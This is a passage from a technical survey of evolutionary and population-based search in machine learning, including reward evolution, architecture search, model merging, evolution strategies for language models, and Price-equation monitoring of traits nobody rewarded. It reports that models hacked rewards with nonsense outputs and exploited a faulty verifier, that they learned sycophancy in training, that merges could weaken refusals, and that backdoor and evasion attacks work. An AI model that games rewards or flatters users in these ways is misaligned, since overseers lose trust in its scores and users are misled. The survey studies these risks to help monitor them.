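Population-based training also has a bias toward quick gains. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training. Lowering it usually brings a quick improvement but limits later progress. A population that keeps copying whichever network is ahead tends to lower the rate too soon, and its networks end up worse than one trained with a good hand-tuned schedule. When the search also evolves rewards, the same bias could favour those that bring quick improvement over those that produce better agents in the end.

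### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used this method to evolve rewards. They trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. Two teams of two tried to capture each other's flag on randomly generated maps, and the team with more captures after five minutes won. Players tagged by an opponent went back to their own base.

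Agents that received a reward only for winning or losing learned nothing, because one result after thousands of actions gave them too little to go on. Each agent therefore had its own table of rewards for 13 events. An agent could earn reward when it or its teammate picked up, returned or captured a flag, and when it tagged an opponent. It lost reward when an opponent tagged it or handled a flag successfully. Reinforcement learning maximized the expected total of these rewards, while the outer search maximized the probability of winning:

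J_inner = E[Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ)]

J_outer = P(the agent's team wins)

Here ρₜ is the game event at time t, w is the agent's reward table, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The system periodically compared two agents by their estimated chances of beating each other. The loser copied the winner's network, reward table and training settings. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%.

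Each reward had a 95% chance of being inherited unchanged, so if these chances were independent, about 51% of copies inherited all 13 rewards unchanged (0.95¹³). The agents copied the rewards together with the network, so a useless reward could spread through the population because a good player had it. A reward's spread therefore does not show that it taught the agents anything.

The designers also limited what could evolve. The initial rewards varied in size from 0.1 to 10, but events that helped the team always had positive values and events that hurt it had negative ones. Changes of 20% can't flip a value's sign, so the search could give too much or too little weight to being tagged, but it could never reward an agent for it. This rule probably prevented more strange rewards than any later inspection could have caught.

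To measure how much the evolved rewards helped, Jaderberg and colleagues trained otherwise identical agents with the default points from *Quake*, which gives 6 points for capturing a flag, 5 for a teammate's capture, 2 for tagging an opponent who carries the flag, and 1 for tagging any other opponent, picking up a flag, or returning one. They then tested both groups on "fetch", a version of the game that has no opponents and that neither group had trained on. Agents with the default points scored 14 flags per match and agents with evolved rewards scored 23. A network design that worked at two timescales raised this to 37.

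The comparison used the default points from the game's own scoreboard, and a carefully tuned reward might have done better than those points. The comparison also does not show whether the evolved rewards helped because of their final values or because they changed during training. In the 2017 experiments on DeepMind Lab, Jaderberg and colleagues had found that networks did worse if they trained from the start with the settings the search had ended on. A similar test with the reward tables would have shown whether the final table could train a good player by itself.

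Jaderberg and colleagues plotted the rewards for three of the 13 events over time. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large at first and then fell. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled in relative size. The researchers also cut games into two-second clips and used an algorithm to sort them into 32 kinds of behaviour. Following a teammate became common in the middle of training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common near the end, which fits the larger capture penalty. A more direct test would be resetting that penalty to see whether agents stopped defending.

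Fitness measured only how well agents did against others in the population, so a weakness that all of them shared would not have lowered their fitness. Matches against humans were a useful check for such weaknesses. Teams of two agents scored on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two human players, on maps that neither had seen. But although the agents had trained for 450,000 games, two professional game testers learned to beat a pair of them consistently after practising for six hours on a single fixed map. The testers charted the agents' preferred routes and avoided them. When every game used a new map, the testers won only 25% of the time.

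### Reward tables and learned goals

During training, a Capture the Flag agent might acquire a third objective besides winning and the reward table. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls such an internal objective a mesa-objective, as opposed to the base objective that training selects for. An objective is a mesa-objective only if the trained system itself uses it to search among possible actions or plans. For example, an agent might plan to hold the flag for as long as possible because this usually helped in training, even when doing so would lose the game.

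The reward table is not a mesa-objective of the network, because it belongs to the training program and its numbers need not appear in the network. The distinction is less clear relative to the outer search. Ackley and Littman's evolutionary search produced organisms that learned to satisfy an inherited objective, which comes close to the definition of a mesa-objective. But people had built the evaluation network into the organisms, and evolution only determined which situations it rated highly.

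An auditor can do much more with a reward table than with a goal hidden in network weights. The auditor can log the table after every copy and compare it with other agents' tables and with *Quake*'s default points. They can also change one value and retrain to see the effect, or apply the table to recorded games to find which behaviour earns the most. In the box experiment, this calculation would have shown that a meal earned more than twice as much when the other box was open. Reading the table is not always enough, because few people would guess that the difference between −0.01 and −0.05 could make an agent spend half its life opening empty boxes.

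An auditor examining network weights has to rely on indirect evidence. Jaderberg and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could recover 200 facts about the game from an agent's internal activity, and it recovered many of them. They also found one neuron that was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. These results show what the agent represented but not what it was trying to achieve, because an agent trying to get the flag and one trying to avoid it would both need to represent where it was.

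The agent's own estimate of future reward is closer to a preference. Jaderberg and colleagues found that seeing the flag, other players and on-screen information affected this estimate. But the estimate only predicts rewards from the table, and a separate output of the network chooses the actions. A game in which holding the flag too long meant losing would be a more direct test for a different goal. Ackley and Littman's evaluation network is easier to audit. Its values are also stored as weights, but it produces a single number for each situation, so an auditor can show it a food plant and a predator and compare the numbers.

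Some researchers object that a reward signal need not become an agent's goal. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that led to reward, and an agent can learn habits that earn reward without representing reward as something to pursue. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, similarly argues that evolution selects traits that help organisms survive and reproduce, and that describing this as optimizing for genetic fitness is only shorthand. The essay therefore rejects the common argument that, because people use contraception, AI systems will also abandon the values their designers trained them to hold. It suggests that evolution might instead be weak evidence that they will keep those values.

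How far the objection applies depends on the learner. Apart from occasional random moves, the agent in the box experiment always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, so reward is its goal in any practical sense. A Capture the Flag agent can choose actions without comparing predicted rewards, so it could simply have learned good habits. But its network received the previous reward as an input at every step, so it had the information it would need to pursue reward. Knowing what facts the network represents does not settle whether the agent pursued reward.

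Even if the objection is right, evolved rewards still matter because they determine which habits training strengthens. A bad reward can produce bad behaviour whether or not the agent cares about reward. The objection is a reason to check more than the reward table, since an agent can learn something undesirable from a table that looks fine.

### Rewards that keep changing

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), simulated entities in a simple ecosystem modified their own reward functions as they learned during their lifetimes, without outside intervention. They gave up a behaviour that had initially earned reward but was harmful in the long run, and they responded appropriately to new items in their environment. The paper contrasts this with methods that reward exploration for its own sake, where the designers have already decided that exploring matters most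 and an agent may abandon a behaviour that helps it survive for something merely new.

If agents can change their rewards, approving the initial reward is not enough, so a monitor also has to record later versions. Survival is a good test of whether an agent has given up a harmful behaviour, but it does not reliably reveal rewards that drift without affecting survival. Such drift could happen in an evaluation network once good behaviour is inborn.

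Language models can also write reward functions as code, which gives a search far more freedom than 13 numbers with fixed signs. A program can reward anything the simulator measures, and a small edit can turn a penalty into a reward. People can still read the code, but the box experiment suggests they may not foresee what an agent will learn from it. One check that needs little compute would be to run each new reward function on recordings of behaviour that people have already judged. A function that scores a bad recording above a good one deserves a closer look before any agent trains on it. If the search discards such functions automatically, it will come to favour functions whose mistakes involve behaviour missing from the recordings, much as Ofria's filter favoured organisms that passed his test. A second set of recordings, never used for selection, could help reveal whether this is happening.

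## Architecture search and swarm search: what the selected designs have in common

Population-based training favours quick gains because it compares networks that are still learning. Architecture searches have a stronger form of this bias. A search may have to score 20,000 designs, and fully training a large image classifier is slow, so the search usually trains small versions briefly and scores those. The score then partly measures how fast a design learns, but the designers want to know how well it performs once fully trained.

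### Scores from short training

In the search by Real and colleagues, each candidate describes two cells, which are small blocks of operations that the program stacks repeatedly to build a network. Each cell takes two inputs and adds five nodes. Each node applies two operations, such as convolutions, to earlier results and sums the outputs. Every candidate trained for 25 epochs, or passes through the training images, during the search. They then enlarged the best designs and trained them for 600 epochs, so the scores that decided which designs reproduced were measured after about 4% of the final training length.

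Scores from short training runs are also noisy. The search guards against lucky scores by removing the oldest network in each cycle, so an architecture lasts only if its descendants keep scoring well when trained from scratch. Real and colleagues tested this explanation in a toy search where noise in the score was the only difficulty, and removing the oldest candidates worked better there too.

This rule protects against lucky scores but not against a consistent error in the scoring. An architecture that learns unusually fast does so every time it is retrained, so its descendants keep passing the test.

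Real and colleagues found one trait that their searches favoured, a high number of connections into a cell's output. In the final populations, this number was three standard deviations above the average for random designs. They then trained networks with different numbers of these connections and confirmed that accuracy rose with the number. When a trait spreads during a search, varying it by hand like this is a good way to check whether it helps.

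### Wide and shallow cells

*Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019) compared the cells produced by five search methods. Only AmoebaNet, the design from Real and colleagues, came from evolution. NASNet and ENAS came from reinforcement learning, and DARTS and SNAS came from gradient descent, which adjusts a blend of all possible operations and then keeps the strongest.

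Despite these differences, most of the cells were wide and shallow. Depth here is the number of connections on the longest path from input to output, and width is roughly the number of nodes connected directly to the cell's inputs. A five-node cell has a width of at most five and a depth of at least two. AmoebaNet was a partial exception, with a width of four and a depth of four.

To find out why searches chose such cells, Shu and colleagues rewired them at random and trained the variants on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. The original DARTS cell learned fastest, and deeper, narrower variants learned more slowly. At ten times the usual learning rate, one of the deeper variants did not learn at all. Changing the operations but not the wiring barely affected learning speed.

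A standard result about gradient descent suggests a reason. After N steps at a constant learning rate γ, the expected squared size of the remaining gradient is at most

2(f₀ − f*)/(Nγ) + Lσ²γ

where f₀ is the starting error and f* the lowest possible error. L measures how abruptly the gradient changes from place to place, and σ² measures how much it varies between training examples. Shu and colleagues found that wide, shallow cells have smaller values of both, so training can follow the gradient more reliably.

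These cells did not reliably end up more accurate. For every method except AmoebaNet, at least one of 13 random rewirings beat the original cell after full training. Shu and colleagues also rewired all five cells to be as wide and shallow as possible. Test error fell for all five on CIFAR-100, but rose for four on CIFAR-10 and for all five on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. The searches had therefore favoured fast learning more than final accuracy justified. A short test rewards fast learning directly, so this is not trait hitchhiking.

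### Whether searched networks are easier to attack

A preference for fast learning might be harmless if it only lowered accuracy slightly. Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, tested whether it also makes networks easier to attack. They compared designs from ten search methods with seven hand-made networks, such as ResNet, and trained all of them the same way for 600 epochs. AmoebaNet was again the only design from a population-based search. Of the other nine methods, six used gradients (DARTS, DrNAS, PC-DARTS, PDARTS, SGAS and SNAS), two used reinforcement learning (NASNet and ENAS), and one picked a design at random from the search space.

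| Attack | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an image imperceptibly so that the network gives it a chosen wrong label | On CIFAR-10, over 90% success against searched networks for the easiest label and over 75% for the hardest, with hand-made networks more resistant |
| Poisoning | Gives some training images random labels | With 20% of CIFAR-100 labels randomized, searched networks lost about 4 points more accuracy |
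| Backdoor | Alters the network so that a trigger pattern produces a chosen label | On CIFAR-10, nearly 100% success against most searched networks, at a cost of under 3 points of normal accuracy |
| Stealing | Trains a copy on the network's answers | Copies of searched networks matched the originals more closely |
| Membership inference | Works out whether an image was in the training data | On CIFAR-100, the attack scored over 0.05 higher on searched networks, while its score on hand-made ones was close to chance (0.5) |

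The searched networks also shared weaknesses. For more than 300 of 1,000 images, attacks succeeded on seven searched networks, while for fewer than ten they succeeded on seven hand-made ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because there were only seven hand-made networks but more than seven searched ones.

Pang and colleagues think the cause is the same smoothness that makes these networks quick to train. An evasion attack repeatedly changes the image x by a small step:

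x ← x + α · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The attack then limits the total change so that people will not notice it. Training follows a gradient to adjust the weights, and the attack follows one to adjust the image, so a network with smooth, consistent gradients is easier both to train and to attack. Before training, the searched networks' gradients varied more than 100 times less between examples. The other searched networks had a similar level of vulnerability to several attacks, but the random design did not share it. This gives some further support, because it suggests that the weakness came from selection and not just from the set of available designs.

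Pang and colleagues also tested the suspected cause by making the DARTS cell deeper and replacing its skip connections, which pass a signal along unchanged, with convolutions. The success rate of evasion for the hardest label fell from 86.7% to 65.6%, and that of the backdoor attack from 99.9% to 84.2%, but the changes made poisoning more damaging. Depth is probably not the whole explanation, since the searched cells ranged from two to four connections deep and most were about equally easy to attack.

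Other studies support this only in part. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that searched networks resisted simple attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 better than hand-made ones did, but were worse against strong attacks. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) describes a gradient-based search that scores networks on both ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack. After training on attacked images, its networks were both accurate and robust. This suggests that searches produce fragile networks because the score leaves robustness out, although the study did not repeat the experiment by Pang and colleagues.

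The evidence about population-based search in particular is thin, since it rests on one evolved design. These studies show that a search can strongly favour a property its designers did not ask for, and that very different search methods can favour the same property. They do not show that a search will produce a system with aims of its own, because an image classifier that is easy to fool does not pursue anything. The practical lesson for monitoring is that accuracy on new images did not reveal the weakness. Nearly all the networks scored about 97% on CIFAR-10, and only separate attacks distinguished them.

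### Blending language models

Searches over the weights of language models start with models that already have complex behaviour, including behaviour learned from any safety training. Model Swarms, the particle swarm method from Feng and colleagues, moves fine-tuned models through the space of possible weights, guided only by a function that scores each model. The score can be accuracy on a benchmark or the output of a reward model, a network trained to predict what people prefer.

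Evolutionary merging searches for a recipe instead. In the method from *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), a candidate can be a list of mixing weights. In its simplest form, layer l of the merged model is

θₗ = w₁ₗθ₁ₗ + w₂ₗθ₂ₗ + …

where θ₁ₗ is that layer in the first source model and w₁ₗ is its share. The search builds the merged model, scores it, and varies the recipes that do well. It can also evolve the order in which text passes through layers from different models.

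Merging can remove a wanted behaviour even when the scoring program works correctly. Suppose one source model is good at mathematics and another refuses dangerous requests. If the score covers only mathematics, the search will not penalize a recipe that weakens the refusals. Switching to another optimizer would not solve this. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Bayesian optimization, which uses past results to predict which recipe to try next, can produce merges of similar quality with far fewer evaluations. But it would still not account for anything the score omits.

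It would be useful to run the same refusal tests on the source models, the selected merge and several merges with random recipes. If the random merges also refused less often than the sources, the likely cause would be merging itself, whereas if only the selected merge refused less often, the likely cause would be selection. The random design was a similar control in the experiment by Pang and colleagues.

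### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, or ES, use a population in a different way. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of language models with up to eight billion parameters. Each step starts with one model, θ. The program makes 30 copies and adds a different set of random noise, εᵢ, to each copy's weights. It scores the copies and converts each score Rᵢ into a z-score, Zᵢ, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations. It then discards the copies and updates the original model:

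θ ← θ + (α/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here N is the number of copies and α is the step size. If three copies scored 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60, their z-scores would be about −0.9, −0.5 and 1.4. The model would move toward the noise that produced the third copy and away from the noise that produced the other two. No candidate survives to be copied, so a single trick cannot take over the population as it could in a tournament.

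The model can improve even when every randomly changed copy scores worse than it does. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a seven-billion-parameter model trained on small Sudoku puzzles. Partway through training, the share of copies that beat the original fell to around zero, yet the original kept improving. With billions of parameters, all the random changes are almost the same size and do about the same damage. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss and leaves the differences due to the direction of each change. Moving toward the best copy alone also worked, but not as well as combining all 30.

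A monitor therefore needs to test the updated model rather than the highest-scoring candidate. The candidate is a damaged copy that the program is about to discard, and it may behave differently from the model that people will use. Scoring the updated model at each step adds only one evaluation to the 30 that the search already makes.

### Whether evolution strategies hack rewards less

Qiu and colleagues say that ES is less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Their evidence comes from one task, in which they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give concise answers. The reward was highest when an answer had the same length as the shortest correct one:

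R = −|length of answer − length of shortest correct answer|

If the shortest answer to a question is "Red", any three characters would earn full marks. The comparison method was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. GRPO can include a penalty for moving away from the original model. The table gives averages over four runs, leaving out any that hacked the reward. The last column shows how far the model's outputs moved from those of the original, measured by KL divergence.

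| Method | Penalty weight | Hacking seen | Reported reward | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | Yes | 0.867 | 0.861 |
| GRPO | 0.01 | Yes | 0.871 | 1.354 |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | No | 0.911 | 1.591 |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | No | 0.881 | 1.384 |
| ES, less noise | None | No | 0.889 | 0.274 |
| ES, more noise | None | No | 0.919 | 0.813 |

With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols, but it stopped once the penalty was large enough. ES did not do this even without a penalty. ES therefore needed less protection on this task, though it may still be able to hack a reward.

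The GRPO baseline may also be unreliable. On Countdown, a puzzle where the solver must reach a target number by arithmetic, Qiu and colleagues reported 37.3% accuracy for ES and at most 14.8% for GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same model and ES method but got 53.0% for ES and 56.4% for GRPO. They suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation could explain the discrepancy. If GRPO's accuracy depends that much on setup, its hacking in one experiment may too.

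Qiu and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism by which ES could avoid some hacks. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains that ES aims to maximize the average reward of the noisy copies rather than the reward of one exact model. Suppose that an honest strategy earns 0.6 in every copy. A hack earns 1 when it works, but the noise breaks it in 70% of copies, which then earn 0.2. The hack averages 0.44, so ES favours the honest strategy. If the noise breaks the hack in only 10% of copies, it averages 0.92 and ES favours the hack. The mechanism therefore protects against fragile hacks, but it may not help when an evaluator accepts any answer of the right form, because many slightly different answers may fool it.

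A sharp drop in the scores around a solution does not distinguish a hack from a real skill. Qiu and colleagues argue that a hack usually lacks good solutions around it, but Dailey and colleagues found that late in Sudoku training, an honest solver also scored far above all the noisy copies around it.

The setting in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) could provide a stronger test. GRPO trained a model against a faulty answer checker, and the share of test answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. The model already exploited the fault often at the start, so the experiment measured how training makes an existing hack more frequent, not how it discovers one. Running ES from the same starting point would show whether the hack becomes frequent more slowly than under GRPO.

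A related comparison suggests that using a population gives little protection by itself. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rebuilt 32 real regulations without the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the loopholes. An evolutionary search with the same budget found 53%, about as many as sampling many answers from the untrained model. This search evolved text and did not change the model's weights, so it is only indirect evidence about ES. No independent test of Qiu and colleagues' claim appears to have been published.

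### Side effects of evolution strategies

Abdi and colleagues looked more closely at whether ES damages abilities that the reward doesn't cover. They trained Qwen on 200 Countdown puzzles and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. After about 200 steps, further training with ES brought little gain on Countdown, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

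Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain why the weights move so far. Most directions in a model with billions of weights have almost no effect on the task. The rewards say little about these directions, so ES takes a random walk along them. After T steps in a model with d weights, the expected distance from the start is about

α√(dT/N)

They trained a model with about four billion weights, using α = 0.00075 and N = 30. The formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the weights about a hundredth as far. Unlike trait hitchhiking, a random walk does not depend on correlation with the reward, so repeated runs should drift in different directions.

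The effect on behaviour was mixed. After training on four tasks in turn, the ES model had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO model had risen to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. Relative to the change on the task being learned, ES also changed the model's answers on other tasks more than GRPO did, but the size of this difference varied greatly between runs.

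Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that large weight changes cause forgetting. They found that a small share of the larger changes accounted for nearly all the improvement on the task. With suitable settings, the model mostly kept its other abilities, so they attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on small training sets.

They also found that ES, which uses a population, narrowed the model's answers less than GRPO, which does not. They measured how often at least one of 16 or 32 attempts at a problem was correct, which depends partly on the model trying different approaches. After training on school mathematics problems, GRPO did worse than the original model on both measures in 15 of 18 comparisons, while ES improved both on average.

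All of these tests measure ability, not whether a model still refuses dangerous requests, answers honestly or behaves the same when there are no signs of monitoring. The literature appears to include no safety tests of models before and after ES training. Such tests matter even if ES does hack rewards less, because a random walk through the weights could weaken safety training without raising the score. The reward alone cannot settle the question. For example, *ESSA* (2025) applied a related method to a Llama model and raised its score on a learned model of human preferences from 1.8 to about 2.9, but that rise could mean either that the model became a better assistant or that it learned to exploit the preference model.

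## Predicting the spread of a trait that nobody rewarded

Tests before and after training can show that a behaviour has changed, but not whether selection changed it. Animal breeders have the same difficulty. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing parents only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter snouts. Soubki and colleagues use these foxes to illustrate trait hitchhiking. They measure it in language models with George Price's 1970 equation, which splits a trait's change into the part that comes from selection and the part that arises between parent and child.

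### The Price equation

Fitness in the Price equation means the number of children a candidate leaves, which depends on its score but is not the same as the score. Let w be a candidate's relative fitness, its number of children divided by the population average, so that w averages 1. Let z be the amount of the trait the candidate has, which can be a quantity, such as program length, or 1 for carriers and 0 for the rest.

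Suppose first that children are exact copies. A candidate with w = 2 then counts twice in the next generation's average, and one with w = 0 does not count at all. The average trait changes from E[z] to E[wz], and because E[w] = 1, the difference is a covariance:

E[wz] − E[z] = E[wz] − E[w]E[z] = Cov(w, z)

Children usually differ from their parents. If Δz is the average difference between a candidate's children and the candidate itself, the full equation is

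change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E[wΔz]

The covariance is the selection term, and E[wΔz] is the transmission term. The equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds for any trait and any method of selection. Harris (2026) derives the same result in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, as a first step toward a long-run model of AI systems that design their successors.

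For a trait that a candidate either has or lacks, the covariance is p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀), where p is the share of carriers, w₁ is their average relative fitness and w₀ is that of the others. Suppose half the candidates carry a trait and leave 1.2 children on average, while the others leave 1.0. The population average is 1.1, so the relative fitnesses are about 1.09 and 0.91, and the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.045. The trait's share therefore rises from 50% to 54.5% in one generation. If carriers keep the same advantage, the share reaches about 86% after ten generations.

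The first generation is not enough to tell whether the trait caused the advantage. The trait may have no effect and just be more common among good designs. Suppose good designs leave an average of 1.5 children and bad ones 0.5, and that 70% of carriers and 50% of the others start with a good design. Carriers again average 1.2 children and the others 1.0. But as the bad designs die out, the carriers lose their advantage, and the trait levels off at 58%.

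A trait can also spread when carriers and non-carriers are equally fit. If a language model rewrites each candidate and adds the trait to 10% of the children of non-carriers, the covariance is zero and the whole increase in carriers comes from the transmission term. The table compares the share of carriers in the three situations.

| Generation | Trait raises fitness | Trait only accompanies good designs | Language model adds trait |
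|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 55% |
| 2 | 59% | 57% | 59.5% |
| 3 | 63% | 58% | 64% |
| 5 | 71% | 58% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 86% | 58% | 83% |

It is hard to tell from a trait's share alone whether the trait raises fitness or the language model just keeps adding it, but the covariance distinguishes the two immediately. The covariance also falls quickly for the trait that only accompanies good designs, from 4.5 percentage points in the first generation to 2.4 and then 0.9.

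Hitchhiking can spread a trait well beyond 58% when good designs are rare. If a single candidate with the trait develops a much better design, its descendants inherit both. The trait can then spread through the whole population with that lineage, as a useless reward could have done in Capture the Flag.

### Tests on language models

In their experiments, Soubki and colleagues treat a model's possible answers as the population. An answer's relative fitness is its probability after a training update divided by its probability before. If an update raises an answer's probability from 2% to 3%, its relative fitness is 1.5. Any trait that depends only on the text, such as flattering the user, stays the same whichever version of the model wrote the answer, so its transmission term is zero.

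Their first test replaced the language model with a table of probabilities for 512 prompts, with 16 possible actions each. Each of the 8,192 combinations had a random quality that set its chance of earning reward. Some also had a trait that correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. They trained the table with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method they compared with evolution strategies. The trait became more common when its correlation with quality was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward was the same in every case.

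The Price equation reproduced these changes exactly. This match was guaranteed because the equation is an algebraic identity and the researchers knew every probability. The informative result is that training changed a trait that did nothing to earn reward.

Next they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on arithmetic questions with four options. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a user's suggested answer, which was correct with a probability of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% depending on the run. The model earned reward only for correct answers. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question. The researchers repeated every condition three times.

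To measure sycophancy, they showed the model 512 further questions, each with two different wrong suggestions. They compared how often it chose a particular wrong option when the user suggested that option and when the user suggested another. The difference is zero if the model ignores suggestions, even if it favors option A, and one if it always copies them.

Models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. When suggestions were correct 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no suggestions, the effect was close to zero at the end of training. The researchers estimated the covariance at each update from one set of answers and measured sycophancy directly from another. By the end, the average estimate in each condition was within 0.033 of the measured change.

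This was a less pure case of hitchhiking than the floppy ears, because copying the suggestions could itself earn reward. Guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, while copying suggestions that are correct half the time gets half of them right. That probably explains why the behaviour appeared when suggestion accuracy was somewhere between 25% and 50%. It still fits the researchers' definition, because the scoring never used the suggestion. The answer key was accurate, so there was no scoring error to fix, yet training still taught the model to follow wrong suggestions.

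### Traits inside the model

Soubki and colleagues also tracked traits that are not visible in the answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, on a two-billion-parameter model as it trained on school mathematics problems. Before training, they chose the five features most strongly associated with correct answers, the five most associated with wrong ones, and five with almost no association. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, so the same text always produced the same feature values and the transmission term stayed at zero.

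Features associated with correct answers generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers generally became weaker. Across the ten features in these two groups, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. Most of the change happened in the first three to five of the 20 updates, though the model's accuracy kept improving after that. A feature's association with success at the start of training therefore indicated the direction in which it would probably change, but not by how much.

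When they trained all the layers, the features could now respond differently to the same text, so the transmission term was no longer zero. Its average size was 55% of the average change for features associated with correct answers, but only 2% for those associated with wrong answers.

One feature's average fell over the first three updates even though selection favoured the feature. In the first run, selection raised the average by about 0.10 and transmission lowered it by about 0.15. The two effects also opposed each other in the other two runs, and fresh samples confirmed this. Someone who logged only the feature's average might have concluded that selection was working against it.

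### From answers to designs

A search over programs or agents has actual parents and children, so a monitoring program can measure relative fitness by counting each candidate's children. This is simpler than in reinforcement learning, where it would have to estimate how the probability of a text has changed. Soubki and colleagues note that Altenberg applied the Price equation to genetic algorithms in 1995.

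Transmission, however, matters much more, because a child program always differs from its parent in some way, whereas the text of an answer does not change when the model updates. When a language model writes the child, the differences are also systematically biased. The model may tend to add comments, catch errors or use a familiar library whether or not these help. The narrowing that Gurkan and colleagues saw without selection came entirely from such biases.

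Transmission can also hide selection. In the example with a 20% fitness advantage, suppose rewriting removes the trait from 10% of carriers' children. Selection raises the share from 50% to 54.5%, and rewriting then lowers it to 49%. The trait appears to be dying out slowly, but it would start to spread if the designers switched to a language model that preserved it.

The same problem affects fitness itself. If the trait z is fitness, the selection term becomes the variance of fitness divided by its average, which cannot be negative, so average fitness cannot fall without mutation. This is Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Harris points out that average fitness can fall when mutation is substantial, and that AI systems that redesign their successors could change a lot in one generation.

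Particle swarms and evolution strategies fit the equation less well, because their candidates leave no children to count.

### Covariance as a monitor

To apply the equation in each generation, the system scores every candidate, or a random sample, for a list of chosen traits. Once the next generation exists, it records the covariance between each trait and the number of children, and compares children with their parents to obtain the transmission term. The two add up to the change in each trait's average, which makes it easy to check the records for mistakes.

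The covariance with the evaluator's score is also worth logging, because the two covariances can differ. If networks that trained quickly did reproduce sooner in the search by Real and colleagues, a monitor that tracked only accuracy could have missed it.

Developers already log traits in a similar way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking flags for misaligned behaviour across reinforcement learning steps and using them to investigate causes and decide whether to continue or modify a run. The score is a poor substitute for such a log. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes tests of language models in four environments with small loopholes and reports that standard performance monitoring can easily miss the resulting risks.

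Trait scores from tests can be misleading too. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. That is encouraging for this kind of monitor, because covariance depends on differences between candidates, so an error that shifts every trait score equally doesn't change it.

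The covariance explains a change after it has happened but does not forecast the next one. In the example of good and bad designs, projecting the first generation's 4.5-point gain over ten generations would have predicted a share of 95%, but the actual share was 58%. Soubki and colleagues say that forecasting would need further assumptions about how the model and the trait change during training.

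Small populations add a lot of noise. If 100 children each draw a parent at random and half the parents carry a trait, chance alone typically moves the trait's share by about five points, which is as large as the effect of the 20% fitness advantage. Averaging the covariance over ten generations reduces the noise to about 1.6 points per generation, but by then the trait may be common. Testing many traits also creates false alarms. With 100 traits, about five will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance in any generation.

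Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates a rich-get-richer pattern in reinforcement learning, so a trait that gains an early lead by chance may extend it. The forked runs that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed could help expose such a lead.

A rare trait produces a small covariance even if it is very successful. If 1% of candidates carry a hack that doubles their number of children, the covariance is only one percentage point. Dividing the covariance by the trait's variance, p(1 − p), gives the difference in relative fitness, which is almost 1. This ratio is a better early warning, though it is extremely noisy with only one or two carriers.

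Frequent logging matters most when the population is changing quickly. In the experiment that trained all the layers, Soubki and colleagues compared models three updates apart. In the first comparison, a few answers had become so much more probable that they dominated the estimate, and the 512 samples were only as informative as six to twelve ordinary ones.

The list can include only traits that somebody has thought of. Tracking internal features partly avoids this, since a program can log thousands of them before anyone names them, but a person then has to work out what a rising feature means.

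When the log shows an unwanted trait, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. Like Ofria's filter, the penalty could favour candidates that have the trait in a form the measurement misses, so it would be safer to keep another measurement that never affects selection.

### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

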